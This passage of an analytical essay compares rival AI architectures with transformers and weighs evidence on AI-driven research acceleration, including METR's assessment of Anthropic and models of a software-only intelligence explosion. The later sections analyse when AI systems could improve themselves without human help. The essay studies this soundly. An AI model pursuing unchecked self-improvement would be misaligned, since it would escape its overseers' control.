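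The ARC results don't show whether a model can keep improving at one job for a year, as an employee does. A game takes a person minutes, and the notes from it fit in a prompt. A year of work produces far more information, much of it never written down, and it may be months before anyone says whether a decision was good.

Physical work also remains difficult, even for systems built for it. Waymo's driving software isn't a language model and does learn from experience, but a journalist writing in Transformer reports that it has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The journalist passed a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Driving is common enough to justify the expense of so much practice, but most physical jobs aren't, so a robot that needed nearly as much for each new job would be of little use, however large its model.

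## What have rival architectures achieved?

The most successful rival so far replaces only part of the transformer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, uses a different kind of memory in about three-quarters of its layers and keeps attention in the rest. Researchers who want to move further from the transformer have interesting results with robots and puzzles, but none has yet shown a system that can do as wide a range of work as language models.

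### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

Yann LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts the next frame of a video has to guess at every leaf on a tree, although the leaves hardly matter to a robot reaching for a cup. A JEPA predicts a summary instead. An encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers, z₁, and the next scene into another list, z₂. A predictor takes z₁ and the robot's action a, and training reduces its squared error:

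‖predictor(z₁, a) − z₂‖²

The encoder could give every scene the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but the summary useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) calls this representation collapse. To prevent it, researchers penalise summaries that vary too little, or compute z₂ with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains how such a model plans. The system encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first part of the plan, looks again and repeats the search. The paper describes earlier results with this method as "promising yet still limited".

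The best-known result comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2. After a modest amount of training on robot data, it could direct a robot arm to move objects it had never seen, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), though searching for each action takes a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, also cites some evidence for LeCun's central idea. In one study, training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct the image, made its internal representations useful for choosing actions.

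V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers. JEPA mainly changes what a network learns to predict, so it competes with next-token prediction more than with the transformer. Researchers have compared JEPA models with other vision and robot systems, but comparing them with a language model at equal compute would be hard, because a JEPA produces neither text nor pictures.

### Trial and error alone

Richard Sutton prefers systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. The classic method is temporal difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. Suppose a game program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% one move later. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position by a tenth of the difference, to 52%, without waiting for the game to end. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system turned out to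 use the same algorithm.

Learning from experience works very well in games, but a company can't run a million trial product launches. A world model could help by letting the system practise in simulation, but Transformer reports that for now this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. There is no equal-compute comparison with language models here either, because no system trained purely on experience attempts the broad tests that language models take.

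### A memory of fixed size

In full attention, the KV cache grows with every token, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Linear attention replaces the cache with a table of numbers, S, that never grows. One common way to update the table is the delta rule:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k is the new token's key and v is its value. Sk is the value the table currently returns for that key, so the rule writes only the difference between v and Sk, scaled by β. To look something up, the model multiplies S by a query. State-space models such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size state and update it with each token.

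If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the table holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A standard attention cache stores 256 per token, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens and is about 1,600 times larger after 100,000. But at most 128 keys in the table can be completely distinct from one another, so later entries start to blur earlier ones. A model that has to find one exact name in a long contract may therefore fail. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says this kind of weakness has limited the use of linear attention in products. Language models built purely on fixed-size memories or similar substitutes have stayed below 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

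Hybrids avoid the problem by keeping some attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers in such models help determine what information to look up, and the attention layers retrieve it.

The equal-compute evidence for hybrids is good. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that their hybrid beat full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a separate team describes a 7-billion-parameter hybrid trained to match its own Olmo 3 in nearly everything except architecture. In three of every four layers, the hybrid uses linear attention where Olmo 3 uses attention restricted to recent tokens. It reached Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about two on that test, and did clearly better on long texts.

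Moonshot then tried the idea at full scale. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro use linear attention. In K3.1 Pro, the other 24 no longer read the whole text either, but only up to 2,048 earlier tokens that a learned index picks for each lookup. Moonshot says on its product site, Kimi (2026), that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. That figure also includes the effects of a sparser mixture of experts, better data and new connections between layers, so the gain from linear attention alone must be smaller.

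### Learning after release

The delta rule is a small example of continual learning, which Sutton thinks language models lack. Each write adjusts the table to reduce its error on the newest token, so this part of the network learns as it reads. But the table is small, and it starts empty in each new conversation.

To learn something lasting, a model needs its parameters changed, but training on a new task tends to damage its performance on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix old examples in with the new. Another is to freeze the model and train a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, a layer with a frozen matrix W uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that the developer trains. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of width 8 add only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4%. Removing the add-on restores the original model, but the add-on may be too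 small to store years of experience.

Updating a model's parameters during the test has worked in puzzle contests. ARC Prize attributes the success of the 2024 and 2025 winning entries partly to test-time adaptation, which means further training on the puzzles to be solved. However, each update only has to last for one set of puzzles, so the contests don't test whether learning can build up over many different tasks.

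### A tiny network that revises its answer

Some of the most surprising results have come from networks thousands of times smaller than a language model. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 27 million parameters, called HRM. It reasons by repeatedly updating its internal numbers, rather than by writing text as a language model does, and produces no output until it has a complete answer.

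It has two modules, which its designers compare to slow and fast processes in the brain. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow one stays fixed, then the slow module updates once, using the result. After two rounds, the network produces a draft of the whole answer. An outer loop repeats this process from the state the network has reached, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares each draft with the correct answer and adjusts the parameters straight away, so the network learns to improve on an unfinished attempt.

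The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which was not pretrained on text, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles its developers had never seen, and only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The 32% was still impressive for a model of its size, but the brain-inspired design contributed little to it. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same program, came within about five points of HRM without any tuning and with less compute.

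The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung drew the natural conclusion and removed most of the machinery. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a scratchpad z. One round works like this:

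1. Update z from x, y and z, several times (six in the Sudoku experiments).
2. Update y from y and z.

TRM does a few rounds per pass and makes up to 16 passes. Doubling its layers while halving the scratchpad updates lowered its score on a set of very hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised the 1,000 training puzzles. Training TRM for ARC took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

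| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM, public puzzles | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM, public puzzles | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM, a simpler TRM (November 2026) | About 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), which merged the answer and the scratchpad into one state. The paper also cites scores of 53.8% and 16.0% for a larger related model, the Universal Reasoning Model. Leading language models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 by then.

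### What can a puzzle solver show about general intelligence?

HRM and TRM must learn a new puzzle's rule during training, not at the test. The developer trains the network on each puzzle's solved examples, in up to a thousand recoloured, rotated or flipped versions. Each version has an identification code with its own trainable numbers. At the test, the network receives only the code and the unsolved grid, so the rule has to be in the parameters already.

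*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reported that a published TRM's score fell from 40% to zero when it was given the wrong puzzle codes. The 40% score relied on a vote among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. With the right codes but a single attempt, the model scored 29.25%. ARC Prize had also found that HRM needed few other puzzles to learn from. It scored 31% when trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, compared with 41% in the full setup.

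The loops themselves seem to help more on Sudoku than on ARC puzzles. Roye-Azar's team found that TRM's accuracy on ARC puzzles was 38.25% after its first step and only 40.5% at the end. On the hard Sudokus, Glass and colleagues raised their model's score from 85.1% to 96.7% by letting it make 64 passes instead of 8. A plausible reason is that a Sudoku solver can keep correcting a grid that breaks the rules, while a network that has misunderstood an ARC puzzle has nothing to check its answer against.

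These systems do more than memorise, because nobody shows them the answers to the test grids. They learn each rule from a handful of examples, without trillions of words of text, as critics of language models say a good learner should. But people supply some of the knowledge by making recoloured and rotated copies of the puzzles, which teach the network that colour and direction usually don't matter. The skills also don't transfer: the version of TRM that did best on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes, and either network has to be retrained for a new kind of puzzle. With 0.01% of the parameters, TRM beat a language model on the puzzles, but the language model could also explain the rules of chess or translate a letter.

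### Do the loops help with language?

HRM's developers have since applied the idea to text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRM-Text*, trained a looping model with a billion parameters for about $1,500 and scored 60.7% on MMLU. They report 96 to 432 times less training compute than several small open models with similar results. They also changed the training method. HRM-Text learned only from questions paired with answers, was scored only on the answers, and could read the whole question at once instead of strictly left to right. Their equal-compute tests separate these changes from the architecture:

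| MMLU score | Ordinary training on the same data | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| HRM | 43.7% | 60.7% |

The looped architecture added 3 points with ordinary training and 7.5 with the new method. But the transformer trained with the new method came within 5 points of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B using about a 160th of the compute, so most of the headline saving did not depend on loops. Some of the training answers also came from larger reasoning models, and the comparison leaves out their compute.

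Other equal-compute studies are less favourable. A looped transformer sends its data through the same layers several times, which makes it deeper without adding parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested such models with up to a billion parameters. Looping helped at a fixed model size, but the benefit shrank with each added loop and eventually reversed. For about the same training compute, a model with twice as many separate layers did better than looped ones, even when each loop had its own small add-on. Two loops did save compute in one setting, where the plain model had trained on twice as much data. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looped models scaled strictly worse than plain ones at equal compute. Adding mixture of experts fixed this, but mixture of experts without loops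 was better still.

### Networks that write programs

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or programs. For an ARC puzzle, the network might propose a hundred short programs, and an ordinary computer then runs each one on the solved examples and rejects any that give a wrong grid. A person can read a program that passes, unlike TRM's parameters, and the program will run on a new grid without further training.

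SOAR, which won second place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize, takes this approach. It uses a language model to search for programs, then trains the model on the results of that search. ARC Prize reports a score of up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly higher than the tiny networks scored. Because SOAR relies on a language model to propose programs, it is hardly a rival to the transformer. Leading language models now do much the same when they run their own code or have a proof checker verify their mathematics. The neurosymbolic idea has succeeded mostly as an addition to language models.

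### Why has nothing displaced the transformer?

Some ideas were weaker than they first looked. HRM's two-speed design added only a few points to its score, and looping a model's layers usually performs worse than adding layers when compute is equal.

But poor tuning could hide a good idea. Glass and colleagues found a mistake in TRM's maze training. The original program rotated mazes along with their solutions, but many mazes have several shortest paths, and the rotated path was often not the one the test expected. Correcting this and improving the training settings raised the same network's score from 85.3% to 94.5%. An unfamiliar architecture can easily lose this much to such problems, whereas thousands of people have had years to find them in transformers. But in ARC Prize's comparison, the transformer was the untuned model, and it still nearly matched HRM.

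Hardware also favours designs that do many things at once. A model with four loops must finish one before it starts the next, so it takes about four times as long to write each token. Ekbote's team avoided this delay by overlapping the loops of neighbouring tokens, but they first had to change how the model combined its inputs. Linear attention had a similar handicap. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention has a speed advantage only in texts of about 8,000 tokens or more, so it became much more attractive once people gave models long documents and long jobs.

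Rivals may have had too little compute, and this explanation for their results is the hardest to rule out. HRM-Text and the largest looped models at Meta used about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, so a better successor might look ordinary at this size. Comparing how fast loss falls as models grow can reveal an advantage that grows with scale, but looped models have shown none so far. In *Sparse Layers*, the exponent relating loss to model size was 0.077 for looped models with mixture of experts and 0.076 for plain transformers.

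Money is less of an obstacle than it used to be. LeCun and Sutskever each raised at least $1 billion after leaving Meta and OpenAI. At the prices used earlier, $1 billion would pay for about seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. But Anthropic spends ten times that much on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. A new approach also takes many failed experiments before anyone knows what to scale up.

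The hybrids suggest that the field is open to good ideas. Moonshot's researchers published Kimi Linear in October 2025 with a 48-billion-parameter model, and nine months later the company released K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could move this quickly because a linear-attention layer fits into an existing model and uses the same data, chips and training methods. A system that learns from a robot's experience has none of these advantages, so its slow progress is weaker evidence against it.

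### What would count as a breakthrough?

Neither a better score on one family of puzzles nor a twofold saving in compute would be enough. At the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, a twofold saving equals less than eight months of progress.

A convincing test would train the new design and a well-tuned modern transformer on the same data, at several compute budgets from perhaps 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP. It would count the compute used by any teacher models and by reasoning at test time, and compare the two designs on a broad range of tasks that neither team had chosen. If the new design were five times as efficient at the smallest budget and fifty times as efficient at the largest, any leading developer would have good reason to pay for a bigger run.

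Rival architectures designed to improve learning rather than make training cheaper need a different test. One possible test is whether a model trained on a few hundred million words, none of them written by another model, can match one trained on trillions. Another is whether a robot can learn an unfamiliar household job in an afternoon, learn a hundred more over the following year, and still do the first.

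## Can better algorithms be found without more compute?

Anyone who invents a better algorithm has to test it, and most tests require compute. A programmer can sometimes prove on paper that a faster routine gives the same result as a slower one, but developers can only find out how well a new architecture or mix of training data performs by running experiments. They therefore run many of these before a final training run, as Denain and Wu describe for Epoch AI.

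If progress depends mainly on these experiments, a shortage of chips slows both the search for better algorithms and the training of models. If good ideas matter more, a laboratory could make up for the shortage with more researchers or with AI systems that do research.

### A formula for research

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combines the two inputs in a formula that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

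software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress is the speed at which algorithms and data improve, and labour includes work by both people and AI systems. Suppose AI tools quadruple a laboratory's research labour. With the same research compute, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a total of 2.9. To make progress four times as fast, it would have to quadruple its research compute instead of doubling it.

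In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains what a fourfold increase in labour from AI would mean. Anthropic would have to be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including the thinking and the meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this point.

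Writing more code doesn't increase a researcher's total output by the same factor, because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled the effect on a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of Kwa's models, output more than doubled. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast.

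Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. With enough researchers, progress could become as fast as you like on a handful of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general formula that allows for a ceiling. With Greenblatt's weights it becomes:

progress ∝ (0.45 × C^p + 0.55 × L^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

C is research compute, L is research labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ equals 1, the formula turns into Greenblatt's. Above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing chips by designing experiments more carefully. Below 1, each input is of limited use without the other, and a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of progress. This table shows how much faster progress becomes under three values of σ:

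| Change in inputs | σ = 0.5 (compute caps progress) | σ = 1 (Greenblatt) | σ = 2 (labour replaces compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× labour | 1.7× | 2.1× | 2.4× |
| 4× labour and 2× compute | 2.8× | 2.9× | 3.0× |
| 10× labour | 2.0× | 3.5× | 4.8× |
| 100× labour | 2.2× | 12.6× | 35× |

The three versions give similar answers for modest changes, so it is hard to tell from today's speed-ups which one is right. Their answers diverge when labour grows a hundredfold, as it might if AI systems could do all the research. At σ = 0.5, progress would then be close to its maximum speed, since no amount of labour could make it more than 2.2 times as fast.

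### What company budgets show

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to changes in prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have used far more compute per researcher. If they need the two in fixed proportions, compute per researcher should have changed little.

They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their first version, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. On that estimate, σ is 2.58, well above 1, so compute would not cap progress.

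The second version assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Chips became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

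The same data thus give two nearly opposite answers, and neither is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not matter, but nobody knows whether it was constant. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is why Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just under the level below which compute caps progress.

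I put little weight on either number, but the comparison shows that the answer depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict results in a large model.

### What earlier inventions needed

The compute used to develop past algorithms gives some idea of whether better ones can be found without more of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

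Many of the improvements took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the researchers trained each model on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now repeat those experiments in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took hardly any FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a model to see whether they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method that spreads a model's training over many chips, is only worth testing on many chips.

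About half of the improvements would have been possible for researchers limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

I think this is good evidence that people can have important ideas using small computers, but weaker evidence that they can find out which ideas are important that way. Barnett counted only the experiments in the first paper on each successful invention, so the totals leave out failed attempts and the later, much larger experiments that persuaded developers to rely on a method. Those later experiments mattered a great deal for the transformer, whose advantage seems to grow with scale. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so the totals may exceed what the inventions required.

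Among improvements that took a significant amount of compute, the total used also grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which a thousand H100s could do in about a month. Most universities couldn't manage that, but a leading company easily could. The compute used to train the largest models has grown faster, at roughly fivefold a year. Published experiments have therefore been shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve, which is some evidence against the idea that only near-frontier experiments count. But Barnett's list doesn't include unpublished methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or any reinforcement learning.

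### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

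METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

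The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says three of them finished training between July and October 2026. These models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Infobae reports that METR also has two other concerns, which are that AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check and that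 Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this very uncertain. It also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's progress sped up then because the company had adopted large-scale reasoning training.

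In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, and says its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information.

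Outsiders can check very little of it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed about it. Still, METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Its staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration at the time. I therefore believe that progress sped up, but the 80% figure is little more than an informed guess.

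### Was it the AI or the chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that faster growth in experimental compute explains much of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, a sensible company will want to give them twice as many chips for the tests.

In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress. The extra labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, measured in orders of magnitude. If METR's 80% is divided in the same proportion, AI accounts for 44%, which is less than half, and research compute for 36%, with 20% left for other causes.

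Accounts from some Anthropic researchers support this. One told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Another said that people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked.

But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its records. The argument also assumes that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones. Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That would be a steep increase, but Anthropic blamed its latest operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so its extra chips probably weren't cheap.

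A rough calculation shows how much difference research compute makes. In the 2025 study that put many benchmarks on one scale, better algorithms and data supplied about 54% of the progress of leading models, and training compute the rest. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old pace, progress from algorithms and data must have become about 2.7 times as fast for total progress to become 1.9 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take about six times the labour with no extra research compute, or 2.7 times the labour if research compute grew in step with it. The 2.7 figure is easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of more than twofold, although Anthropic has had better models since Kwa wrote.

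The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, METR can fairly credit AI with both parts of the gain, since neither would have happened without it. But if Anthropic had been unable to buy the chips, it would have got only the first part. Tadepalli's way of counting is therefore more useful for judging whether better algorithms need more compute.

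### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model completes a task from start to finish under human supervision, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Claude either leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so they may be generous.

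If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Most of the benefit has to come from the work that people and AI do together, and Anthropic's staff told METR the same.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, points out in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI had completed without supervision. He also cites internal figures from OpenAI, whose models succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In METR's tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 80% of programming tasks that take people three hours. Naam admits that the tasks differ, but research inside a laboratory does seem much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

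Whether AI can get around a shortage of chips depends more on how well it chooses experiments than on how much code it writes. A laboratory that learned as much from half the experimental compute would in effect have twice as many chips for research, and by Greenblatt's formula it would progress 1.37 times as fast.

Better choices would also weaken the more pessimistic model, in which compute caps progress. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems are no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI becomes better at this, the cap will rise even if the number of chips stays the same.

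### Could AI improve itself on a fixed number of chips?

Some researchers expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make themselves more capable by improving their own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, or cleverer ones, and these would find the next improvement sooner. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so whether an explosion happens depends on which effect is stronger.

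Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the balance with a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes just over four and the third takes three, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months. Some physical limit would stop this earlier, but efficiency could rise a great deal first. If r is 0.5 and the first doubling again takes six months, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first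 three take three and a half years and progress keeps slowing.

That simple version ignores experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips raises research effort only 1.46-fold, and r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for an explosion. If compute caps progress altogether, the condition is stricter still, because ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, like some other work, models when AI can replace human researchers but deliberately leaves limits on experiments for later.

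Another objection is that past estimates of r are too high. Some methods became more valuable only because training runs grew, and in a software-only explosion training runs would hardly grow. Davidson agrees but thinks the effect is small, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain, approximately. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, which would be a 2.5-fold gain.

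The correction is modest because training compute only tripled between the two models, whereas a comparison with a 2012 design would include more than a decade of compute growth. Davidson guesses that companies compare models a year or less apart, which would keep the distortion small.

I think this partly answers the objection. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction depends on the logarithms of 3.3 and 2.5, and it lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would become 1.1 and stay above the threshold, but 1.2 would become 0.9 and fall below it. If experiments raise the threshold to 1.8, even an estimate of 2 would be too low once corrected. The correction matters little only if r is well above the threshold, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it is. Davidson asks the companies to publish the results of training new methods at the previous year's scale.

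Scale dependence could also make better algorithms harder to discover. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses this problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. If an algorithm as important as the transformer looks ordinary in a small run, a million AI researchers who can run only small experiments may discard it.

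### How far away is a self-sustaining loop?

Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but by Naam's estimate this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Because returns diminish, even fully automating the research wouldn't be enough without a major conceptual breakthrough.

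Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is still too weak, but by a much smaller margin. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or compute. They calculate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since companies introduced coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. The loop would therefore need to be about 1.7 times as strong, and they see signs that it is strengthening.

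Neither estimate is precise. Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the kind of evidence METR found hard to interpret. If the engineers exaggerate, the true figure is below 9% and Naam's larger gap becomes more plausible. But we can't infer much about next year from Naam's argument that AI can't yet do research alone, because Claude quickly went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's research to leading 26%.

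Both estimates date from September, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz takes METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, fully automated self-improvement could be less than a year away. But a doubled rate of progress doesn't show that self-improvement sustains itself. Anthropic rapidly added computing power throughout the period METR studied, so its progress doesn't show how fast it would have improved its algorithms without the new chips.

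## What do universities and theory contribute?

Companies now run nearly all the large experiments in AI, but several of the most important methods they use came from university researchers who had little hardware.

### Where the methods came from

| Method | What it does | Affiliations on the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | Weighs which parts of the input matter most | University of Montreal, Jacobs University Bremen |
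| Adam (2014) | An optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size | University of Amsterdam, University of Toronto |
| Diffusion models (2015) | Generate images by removing noise step by step | Stanford, Berkeley |
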